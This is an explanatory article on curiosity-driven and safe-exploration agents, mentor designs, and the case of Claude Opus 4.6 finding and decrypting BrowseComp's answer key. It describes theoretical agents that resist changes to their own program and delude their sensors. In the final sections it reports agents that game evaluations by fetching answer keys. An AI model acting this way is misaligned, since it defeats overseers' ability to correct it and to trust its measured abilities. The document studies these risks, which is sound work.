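p(y) = Σ b(θ) p(y | θ).

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that this sum mixes two things. The term b(θ) reflects what the agent does not know, and p(y | θ) reflects noise that would remain even if it knew everything. An agent that earns −log p(y), the surprise of an observation, cannot tell them apart. An agent that earns the information gain,

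H(b before y) − H(b after y),

earns a reward only when its uncertainty about the world falls. Here H is the entropy, the same measure of spread that researchers apply to a model's repeated answers. Before making an observation, the agent can work out its expected information gain by averaging over the possible results.

Two coins show the difference. The agent knows that the first coin is fair. It knows that the second is biased but not which way, so it gives equal probability to 90% heads and 90% tails. With logarithms to base 2, which measure information in bits, the expected rewards for a flip are:

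| Flip | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, every flip | 1.00 | 0 |
| Biased coin, first flip | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Biased coin, second flip | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Biased coin, once the agent knows the bias | 0.47 | 0 |

On the first flip, both coins are equally surprising, because either side is as likely as the other. After that, the agent that seeks surprise prefers the fair coin and can keep flipping it forever. The agent that seeks information flips the biased coin until it has little left to learn, and it never has a reason to flip the fair one.

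Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, define an agent that maximises information gain over a very broad class of possible worlds. They show that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the results even of actions it does not take. It also avoids inescapable traps, which makes it careful about its own future learning, but a theorem on exploration and destruction, covered in the next section, limits how reassuring this is.

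### Whether a curious agent would deceive itself

An agent that can affect its own sensors can also earn reward by feeding itself false observations. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this by comparing agents with different aims. It uses an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they arrive.

An agent that maximises an ordinary reward can program the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. If the agent would average a reward of r without the box, Ring and Orseau argue that it will start using the box at the latest when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r). For an average of 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly will also use the box, because it can replace observations of a complicated world with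 a sequence it already knows.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. It wrote the box's program, so it can predict the output and learns nothing from it. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently. In an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that an agent can fake a reward by manipulating its environment but cannot fake new knowledge.

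Ring and Orseau argue for most of their result without full proofs, and their argument about knowledge-seeking covers only an ideal agent that already knows how its environment works. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box must be unable to produce random observations, since otherwise it would be a noisy TV. Orseau conceded in the interview that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that this could count as deceiving itself. That agent's utility depends on how improbable its observations are, much like the surprise reward for the coins. The 2013 agent does not have this weakness, because it learns nothing about the world from random static.

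Ring and Orseau also considered an environment that can alter the agent's own program. The knowledge-seeking agent must then prevent such changes to keep choosing its actions intelligently. They regard the agent's general behaviour as an advantage and suggest that it may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, the incentive to prevent changes is a problem for anyone who wants to correct a system or switch it off. The robot in the off-switch game had a reason to defer because it wanted what was best for the human, but an agent that wants only information has no such reason, and being switched off would end its learning.

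### Harmful experiments can be highly informative

Expected information gain largely removes the incentive to watch noise or invent observations, but it has no term for harm. Suppose the pharmacy agent, which gives a drug combination a 60% chance of being safe, is rewarded only for information. A search that is right 80% of the time has an expected gain of 0.27 bits. Giving the patient both drugs and watching what happens would have an expected gain of 0.97 bits if the reaction settled the question. If the agent has time for only one of these experiments, it will give the patient the drugs.

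The agent's caution about traps would not stop it from badly hurting the patient, because its future learning may be unaffected as long as it can go on working. Information gain falls as the agent learns, but that does not prevent the harm, since a single trial is enough to injure someone. The value of information, by contrast, can count the injury if the developers have put it into the utility function.

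Information gain also doesn't measure relevance. The agent would earn a reward for memorising the serial number of every box on the shelves, even if no nurse would ever need the numbers.

### Curiosity rewards for language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar rewards to language models, mostly to keep a model from settling too early on one way of solving problems. *CDE* (2025) adds a bonus to the ordinary reward when an answer has high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned its wording a low probability. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes a second signal in CDE's method, the disagreement among several networks that each estimate how well an answer will do.

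A model can easily earn a bonus for surprise by writing nonsense, much as the agent in the maze could by changing the channel. *CDE* warns that unlimited exploration could reward improbable, low-quality answers, so it caps the bonus at a fraction of the original reward. If that fraction were one half, a correct answer worth 1 could earn at most 0.5 extra, and an answer worth 0 could earn nothing extra, however unusual it was. Training also gradually shifts from exploration towards answers that score well.

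*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) relies more on the model's own outputs to set rewards. The model produces several chains of reasoning, and its main reward depends on how consistent they are. Comparing the chains isn't useful if they all look alike, so a curiosity reward favours steps to which the model assigned a low probability. A penalty keeps a few extremely improbable words from dominating the curiosity reward. Both rewards come from the model, so the method lacks the outside signal that *CDE* uses to limit curiosity.

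Curiosity can also guide an agent while it is working, without any training reward. The agents in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* operate phone apps. When an agent is uncertain in an unfamiliar app, it looks for information elsewhere and builds a knowledge card about the app, which is meant to reduce its uncertainty later. Like the pharmacy agent, it directs its own learning.

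The safeguards in the two training methods protect answer quality and training stability. Neither curiosity reward has a term for harm, and a gain in accuracy would not show whether a model had become less safe. To find out, researchers would have to compare the share of harmful requests the model refuses before and after curiosity training. If the model can use tools, they would also need to check whether it had become more willing to try risky actions to see what happens, as the agent in Montezuma's Revenge did with the skull.

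## Irreversible mistakes: a theorem on exploration, and learning from a mentor

The agent in Montezuma's Revenge could risk jumping over a skull needlessly because losing only sent it back to the start of the game. Outside a simulator, some mistakes are irreversible. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes there are no such mistakes, and its reassuring results depend heavily on that assumption.

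### The assumption that every state can be reached again

Researchers usually describe an agent's world as a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions that lead from state to state. They often assume that the world is ergodic, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such a world contains no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake.

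An agent that learns from one continuous run needs this assumption because it has to return to a state to learn more about it. *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) includes a proof that if no way of acting connects all the states, no algorithm can keep revisiting every state in a single run. But real settings often break the assumption. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the example of "fatal states", which an agent can enter but never leave.

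Many simplifying assumptions do little harm when they are slightly wrong. For example, an algorithm built for one kind of random noise usually does only a little worse with another. Cohen and colleagues argue that ergodicity is different, because an algorithm that assumes it ignores the one kind of failure it cannot recover from.

The assumption also appears in less obvious forms. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, note that some researchers reset the agent to its starting state from time to time. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. By that standard, a pharmacy agent that has killed a patient and lost its licence counts as performing perfectly, because nothing it could do now would earn more.

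Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which from what it has seen. No learning method can guarantee a good result here without extra assumptions or outside help.

### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues drop the ergodicity assumption and ask what happens to an agent that has to do well in any computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a program can calculate as precisely as needed. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is the reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V(h) be the value of the agent's policy after a history h, and V\*(h) the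 highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V\*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history grows longer.

An agent meets this standard if it eventually does as well as it still can, whatever mistakes it made earlier, so even an agent stuck in a trap can meet it. The standard is still demanding because it covers every environment that a program could describe, however strange.

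The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the real environment has a value that approaches 1. The agent may still earn the maximum reward, even infinitely often, as long as it cannot earn close to the maximum nearly all the time. A pharmacy agent that will always make some errors satisfies this condition.

Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for some number of steps would cause the event with at least some probability ε above zero. So the agent either destroys itself or permanently loses any real opportunity to do so.

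Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this opportunity "incapacitated". They concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that lost this opportunity would almost certainly also lose much of its power to act.

The theorem is just as worrying for everyone else, because it holds for any event. An event such as "the agent gives a patient a fatal combination of drugs" also either happens or becomes inaccessible. A similar result covers agents whose shortfall vanishes only on average over time. For them, the event happens unless opportunities for it become too rare to recur at a steady rate.

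### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof uses a possibility that no amount of experience can rule out. Suppose the agent has carried out a one-step plan four times and will never do so again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Imagine an environment that is identical to the real one until the plan's fifth use, after which every reward is 1. This environment is computable, because a program can copy the real one and count how often the agent has used the plan.

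The agent never makes the fifth attempt, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the imagined one, the best policy has a value of 1 every time the opportunity arises, since a single action would bring maximal reward forever. The agent's own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin, because it earns only what it would earn in the real environment, where there is no heaven. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of attempts.

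The proof extends to longer plans by induction. If the agent completes the first m − 1 steps of a plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from completing m steps, and the single-step argument applies again. Cohen and colleagues call the result the Try Everything lemma. For every computable plan and every recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent will infinitely often carry out the first m steps of the plan from that situation, however large m is.

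If destruction is accessible, one of those plans causes it with probability at least ε per attempt. The chance of surviving n separate attempts is therefore at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which shrinks to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.001, an agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000. Making each attempt ten times safer means only that it takes about ten times as many attempts to reach the same risk.

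An agent could survive forever if the risk fell quickly enough. If the first attempt carried a risk of 0.001, the second a quarter of that, the third a ninth and so on, the total risk would stay below 0.2%. But the agent cannot make the risk fall by being careful, because, by the lemma, it repeats the same dangerous plan. The environment would have to become safer, for instance if someone locked the dangerous drugs away.

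### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a poor basis for predicting accidents. It describes what happens in the limit and doesn't specify when, so a pharmacy agent that runs for a year and is then replaced may never try anything fatal. The theorem also applies only to agents guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment, and no language-model agent has that guarantee.

The theorem does apply to several theoretical designs. One is an agent based on Thompson sampling, which repeatedly picks a possible world at random, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and acts for a while as if that world were real. Two others, BayesExp and Inq, explore like the knowledge-seeking agents described earlier. Those agents avoid inescapable traps when they pursue information alone, but BayesExp and Inq also guarantee eventually optimal reward, so the theorem applies to them. Cohen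 and colleagues add that all three designs try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

The theorem is most useful as a warning about what to require of agents. Theorists often want agents to have low regret, meaning that they lose little compared with the best they could have done from the very beginning. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, but it is already enough to doom the agent. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. A safe agent also has to leave some questions open, and it will miss a real benefit in any world where the untested action would have turned out well.

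### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent that maximises its expected reward can make this choice on its own. Cohen and colleagues work through an example with two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 0 until some unknown time i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to B always giving 0 and 25% to B giving 1 from the start, and it spreads the remaining 25% over later times. A reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay.

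If the agent always chooses A, its value is 0.5. If it tries B once at the start and keeps whichever action then looks better, its value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so exploring is worthwhile. The factor of 0.9 is there because a failed test earns nothing for one step.

Now suppose the agent tries B at step 100 and gets 0. That rules out every start time up to 100, and the probability that B never pays rises to 102/103, or about 99%. Even if B were certain to pay at the next attempt in every remaining case, another test would be worth at most

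(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is less than 0.5, so the agent permanently stops testing B. If B does begin to give rewards at step 1,000, the agent will never find out and will get half the reward it could have received.

This agent stops testing because it believes further tests are not worth the risk, but with different beliefs it could have continued. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that such an agent's initial beliefs determine whether it avoids traps or heads into them. An agent that started out confident that an untested drug combination was harmless would have no reason to hold back from trying it.

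### Exploring within limits

Designers can also restrict exploration directly. Some methods change the agent's objective, for example by penalising variation in its reward or by having it prepare for the worst outcome within a margin of error. Others let the agent take an action only if it can probably return to its current state, or if the result will probably resemble states it already knows. These rules work well for a robot on rough ground but are less useful for a pharmacy agent, because a rule that allowed only reversible actions would forbid all treatment.

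*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a method in which the agent stays within a set of states it has certified as safe from its measurements, and enlarges that set as its uncertainty shrinks. Exploration ends after a limited number of steps, and the agent then does nearly as well as any policy that stays within the safe area. Such a method needs a safe place to start, and the agent must be able to estimate whether a state is safe before entering it.

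When designers cannot write down what is dangerous, the agent can learn from examples. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trains an agent to assign higher values to actions that experts have taken in the same state, and lower values to behaviour outside the demonstrations. Simulators let an agent make mistakes harmlessly, though it may still meet situations the simulator left out. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood, when parents try to keep the world safe enough that a child might break an arm but not a neck.

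### Mentee: letting someone else explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs. When it needs to explore, it lets a mentor choose the action and watches. The mentor can be a person or an existing program that people trust.

Mentee defers with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. For each whole number m, it estimates the information it would gain, about both the world and the mentor's habits, by handing over control for m steps. If G(m, k) is that estimate as it stood k steps ago, the probability of deferring is

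Σ over m, and over k from 0 to m − 1, of [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min{1, (η/m) G(m, k)}.

The constant η sets how readily the agent defers. With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 2 bits from a single step adds ½ × 0.2, or 10 percentage points, to the probability of deferring. The weights add up to 1, so the total cannot exceed 100%. Including estimates from recent steps makes the agent more likely to continue a long period of observation once it has begun.

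Mentee has two guarantees, provided it does not care about an ever more distant future. Its probability of deferring to its mentor falls to zero, and in the limit it gets at least as much reward as the mentor. The first holds because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it kept deferring at a steady rate, it would keep expecting to learn a steady amount, and would eventually have gained more information than there was to gain. The second holds because, once the agent can accurately predict the results of copying the mentor, it has no reason to accept less reward than the mentor gets.

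Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, while others were traps that gave −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor while deferring to it on about 6.7% of steps. It also did better than the Thompson sampling agent, BayesExp and Inq, which all explored until they fell into traps. The test was easy for Mentee because the mentor knew where every trap was and its random movement was easy to outperform.

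Neither guarantee makes Mentee safe overall. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but when it chooses its own actions, it may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and enter a trap. This is most likely when it has generalised badly from what it has seen.

### Pessimism about what has never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that danger by making the agent assume the worst. The agent ranks its models of the world from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, β, such as 95%. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts, and it follows the policy with the highest such value. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this, or when every policy has a worst case of zero.

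The safety proof nearly reverses the argument for the Try Everything lemma, in which the possibility of great reward drove the agent to try everything. For any event that has never happened, such as the first fatal overdose, we can imagine a world that matches the real one until the event occurs and then gives no reward forever. The agent can never rule this world out, because its experience fits both worlds equally well. As long as this world remains among the models the agent considers, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will do something else or defer to the mentor.

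The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as the agent's models are rich enough to detect it. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gave to the imagined world. But w may be tiny. If it is one in a million, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% requires a β of at least 99.999999%. With a β of 95%, the bound is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period under the mentor's control would improve the bound, because the agent would then start with more accurate beliefs.

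A pessimistic agent can do better than the mentor it learns from. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more often than the mentor does. In the limit, the agent gets at least as much reward as its mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. But the calculation is practical only for very simple sets of models.

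Ebtekar and Cohen reach a similar result with a simpler design. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L, where L is large. Once it is used to good rewards, it can lose far more than it can gain by trying something new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value drops to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability p to a new step leading to −L forever, the predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so with L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough for the mentor to take over.

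The agent also sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor, so that it can learn from several. The chance of starting such a period is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent almost always does about as well as its best mentor. They also give a rate at which the exceptions become rare, which Cohen and Hutter could not do.

They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause a given event. The required L depends on the length of the program needed to recognise the event, and it doubles with each extra bit. An event whose program is 20 bits longer therefore needs an L about a million times larger. A larger L also makes the agent more timid about everything else, because it cannot tell good novelty from bad. It would avoid being the first to discover a useful treatment for the same reason it would avoid being the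 first to cause an overdose.

The design is not computable as it stands. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that the agent might build a successor that lacks the same restraint, and that a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues' agent compares its present situation with past ones in which it asked the mentor what to do, rather than reasoning over every possible world. If its intended action matches the advice it received in a similar enough situation, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks and does what the mentor would do.

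An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), shows why the agent needs some such structure. In its model, each step has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the probability of getting through safely. The possible situations may fall into many small groups, where the right action in one group gives no clue about the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks for help will never have asked about most groups and will have to guess in them. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They show that the problem becomes solvable if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes.

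Both papers rely on what they call local generalisation. If the mentor recommended an action in situation s′, then taking it in situation s adds a risk of at most L × ‖s − s′‖, where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is now a constant that limits how fast the risk can grow with that distance. For instance, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one applies fairly well to the other.

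The 2025 paper extends the method from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It defines regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and each then continues from wherever its own actions lead. This closes the loophole in the older definitions, because an agent that goes to hell while the mentor goes to heaven falls another full point behind at every later step. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret per step and the rate of asking approach zero as the number of steps, T, increases. They count questions separately, whereas some of the systems described earlier subtract a penalty for each one.

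The rate of asking can fall extremely slowly. Apart from constants, it shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

A patient's record has far more than ten relevant dimensions, so under this guarantee the pharmacist would be answering questions almost all day. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting the agent with existing data could help greatly.

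The method also needs a perfect measure of similarity, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. An agent that judged similarity by spelling would treat two drugs with nearly identical names as the same case and would not ask the mentor. The research agents described earlier, which usually failed to notice that a question was missing key details, would have the same trouble.

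### What the mentor has to be

All of these designs require a mentor who avoids disaster, though each depends on this in a different way. The mentor doesn't need to be brilliant, and in most of the designs the agent can end up doing better than the mentor.

| Design | What the mentor must do | Where this could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Explore without causing a disaster | The agent may cause one when it acts alone |
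| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Never set a dangerous precedent | Once an event has happened, the guarantee no longer covers it |
| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | The same, for every mentor in the group | One unsafe mentor is enough |
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | Act by a fixed rule that carries over to similar cases | The agent may misjudge which cases are similar |

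In all four designs, the mentor shows the agent what to do. Many practical systems instead have a person watch the agent and block dangerous actions, which is harder for the person. Cohen and Hutter point out that people avoid some disasters only because the route to them is long and complicated, and might not recognise that route if an agent began to follow it. A pharmacist who would never write a particular series of five orders might still approve them one at a time, because each looks normal.

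Taking over from an agent can also be harder than doing the whole job. Ebtekar and Cohen note that a mentor inherits whatever the agent has already done. A pharmacist who is safe with her own patients may not know what to do with a patient the agent has been treating for a week. The proofs also assume that the mentor responds before anything else happens, which a busy hospital cannot guarantee at night.

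A cautious mentor also limits what the agent can find out. Pharmacists don't test suspicious drug combinations on patients, so an agent that leaves exploration to them will learn only what ordinary practice reveals. If no pharmacist has ever dispensed two drugs together, the agent may not learn whether the pair is safe. It could still search what others have written, but none of these guarantees was designed to cover that kind of learning.

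## Claude Opus 4.6 and the search that ended at the answer key

An agent that only searches and reads can still find information nobody meant it to have. In early 2026, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions about obscure facts that an agent has to find on the web. On two of the questions, the model failed to find the fact, worked out that it was taking a test, and got the answer from the test's answer key.

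### How the search changed direction

Both cases came from a multi-agent set-up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a lead agent that had no search tools, split up the work, and sent other agents to search the web and run code.

Anthropic described the two cases in March 2026, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* summarises its account. In one run, the agents processed about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from dozens of sites in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, the model began to examine the question itself. According to Anthropic, the question was so specific that the model suspected it was contrived.

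The model considered that the question might have no answer and might be meant to test whether an AI would admit this. It also wrote "maybe this is a question from the GAIA benchmark dataset", referring to another test of AI agents, and ruled that out after checking 122 GAIA questions. It worked through other tests it knew of and sent agents to look for BrowseComp. Their web tool could not read the official answer file, so the model found another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and decrypted all 1,266 answers with a password from BrowseComp's public code.

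The model then checked the answer with an ordinary web search in one of the two cases and submitted it directly in the other.

*Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026), a short news digest, reports that one run used 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. If that is the run described above, the model spent about three-quarters of those tokens on ordinary searches for the fact.

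In sixteen other runs, the model tried the same strategy and failed, for instance because a site required a login or the file was in the wrong format. In four cases it abandoned the original search to look for the test and never gave a usable answer.

### A different knowledge gap

The model started by looking for the answer, then switched to working out what kind of question it had been asked. No instruction ruled this out, and there are often good reasons to do it. An agent that suspects a question has no answer can stop searching and say so, which the models in the over-searching experiments often failed to do. Similarly, a pharmacist who receives a very strange prescription should consider whether it is a mistake or a training exercise.

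Once the model believed the question came from a test, the answer key became the most useful thing it could look for. Suppose an agent thinks another ordinary search has a 0.1% chance of finding the fact. It also thinks there is a 50% chance that the question comes from a known test, and a 10% chance of finding the key if it does. Looking for the key then has a 5% chance of success, 50 times that of the ordinary search.

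That calculation is correct if only the right answer matters. But Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could find the answers, and didn't need the answers themselves because OpenAI had already written them down. The agents in TasteVal had a similar reason to look for the scorer.

In a hospital pharmacy, the same behaviour could lead to harm later. Suppose the hospital tests its agent on 50 invented patients before letting it advise on real ones. The agent suspects it is being tested, finds the pharmacist's answer sheet on a shared drive and copies the answers. Because every answer is right, the hospital trusts the agent with real patients, even though the score doesn't show whether it can work out the answers itself.

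### How serious it was

Anthropic does not consider the behaviour a security problem, because it had not restricted the model's search. But it says the case raises concerns about how far a model might go to finish a long, difficult task.

*Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that Anthropic greatly overstated the significance of the case. It points out that the password was in the same public file as the answers and that OpenAI had published the few lines of code needed to use it, so the model merely used its tools on material anyone could open. The post adds that real access controls did work, since login requirements blocked six attempts and file formats stopped three more.

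The critic is right about the skill involved, and the case is no evidence that the model could break real encryption. But an easy route to the answers makes the problem worse for anyone who runs such tests, because a less capable agent could take it too. The objection also doesn't address the model's switch from answering the question to looking for the test. Nobody had suggested this to the model, yet it had the idea in 18 runs. Even the blog calls the model's detour around the file-format restriction "genuinely interesting".

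Anthropic's defence is also fair, but it leaves open whether the model would have obeyed a rule against looking for the answers. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, treats the case as a credible sign that AI systems might get around restrictions elsewhere. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. The case can't support that conclusion, because the model faced technical obstacles but was not told to avoid the answers.

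### How often it happened

Anthropic rechecked the BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a better method for detecting answers that came from test materials.

| Model and set-up | Answers newly flagged | Share of questions | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 0.24% | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 0.87% | 86.81% | 86.57% |
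| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 0.71% | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 0.87% | 82.62% | 82.07% |

When Opus 4.6 ran with several agents, 11 of its answers were flagged. In only two of these did the model work out which test it was taking. In the other nine, it came across leaked answers more directly. The often-quoted comparison between 0.87% with several agents and 0.24% with one is therefore mostly about ordinary leaks.

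That comparison is also weak evidence that using several agents makes leaks more likely. If the two set-ups were equally prone to leaks, 14 cases would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found almost no difference, with 11 flagged answers against 9.

Several agents could still plausibly be riskier than one. An agent told to find BrowseComp's source code may never see the question that led to that order, so it has little reason to object. Several agents can also search for longer in total. Anthropic capped its single agent at 10 million tokens, so the run of 40.5 million tokens was possible only with several agents.

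### Why a long search makes this more likely

When an agent doesn't find a fact early, its failed searches are evidence about what kind of question it was asked. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the question comes from a difficult test, and a round of searching fails 90% of the time on a question of that kind and 60% of the time on an ordinary one. Each failure then multiplies the odds of a test by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so after ten failures the agent should be about 75% sure that the question comes from a test. By then it has also searched the most promising places, so another ordinary search is less likely to help.

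A long search is also more likely to turn up leaked answers by accident. If one search in 10,000 returns a page from the answer key, an agent has a 1% chance of finding such a page in 100 searches and a 9.5% chance in 1,000.

Developers still have a good reason to allow long searches. Opus 4.6 answered noticeably more BrowseComp questions correctly as Anthropic raised the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million. However, better models may need less searching, and an agent that hits fewer dead ends has fewer occasions to wonder why it is failing. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a wiki page about the model, Claude Mythos Preview got a comparable score with 226,000 tokens per question, compared with 1.11 million for Opus 4.6.

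### What the blocklist fixed

A blocklist limits an agent's sources by listing web addresses that its tools cannot open. After flagging the 11 answers from the multi-agent run of Opus 4.6, Anthropic added the leaks to its blocklist and ran those questions again. The model got 8 of the 11 right without the leaks. In the single-agent run, Anthropic marked the three flagged answers wrong instead of rerunning the questions. If it had done the same with the 11, the corrected multi-agent score would have been about 85.9% instead of 86.57%. By either method, the leaks had raised the overall score by less than one percentage point.

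Such blocklists depend heavily on what their makers already know. For another test, Humanity's Last Exam, the tool blocks any address that contains a listed phrase. The phrases cover all of Hugging Face, several homework sites, the paper that introduced the test, and individual posts on X and Hacker News, each of which someone had to find first. The original safeguards for BrowseComp had not stopped Opus 4.6 from reaching a copy of the answers on Hugging Face. flyingpenguin describes a broader fix, a filter that removes search results containing any variation of the name "BrowseComp". This can catch unlisted copies, as long as they mention the test by name.

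Neither measure stops an agent from suspecting that it is being tested. After enough failures, it has the same reason to look for the answer key, and it may again spend the rest of the run searching and never answer the question.

Web addresses are also a poor guide to whether an answer has leaked. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six medical tests. They separated search results that point to test materials, pages that contain the question or its context, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. On one test, MedXpertQA, suspicious addresses came up for about 41% of questions, but the agent retrieved the answer for only about 1%. On MedMCQA, an older test that exam-preparation sites and forums have widely copied, it retrieved the answer for nearly a quarter. Its accuracy on those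 questions was 19% just before it found the answer and 79% just after.

Limiting an agent to reputable sources can change which tests leak. Valyu Deep Research appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. Wang and colleagues found no leaks in a sample of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in PubMed, the leak rate was 78%. A medical agent ought to read those articles when it advises a nurse, so a permanent ban on them would make it worse at its job.

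A leak doesn't always change the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the same 100 MedQA questions. It got 99% right, compared with 97% when web search was turned off, so the leaks could have raised its score only slightly.

### Later models

Agents released since then have also looked for the answers to BrowseComp. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined five open agents and found that they tried to reach test materials in 2.1% to 11.2% of runs, depending on the agent. When the researchers blocked these materials, the overall score of Agents-A1, the agent with the highest rate, fell from 63.4% to 58.3%. On the runs where it had tried to reach test materials, its score fell from 91.6% to 46.5%. Some of that drop could come from losing legitimate sources, because the blocks covered GitHub, a site where programmers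 share code, and dataset pages.

Some of these agents changed direction much sooner than Opus 4.6 did. In several records that Pang and colleagues published, a search result that looked like part of a test attracted the agent within its first 15 or so recorded events. A long run of failures can therefore lead an agent to look for the answer key, but an agent with a good search engine may find it without failing first. One agent read another agent's published record of solving the same question. Another searched for a question's exact wording and found the official answer, although it had already worked out the correct dates from independent sources. The appendix documenting these cases prints several of the answers, so it should also be on a blocklist.

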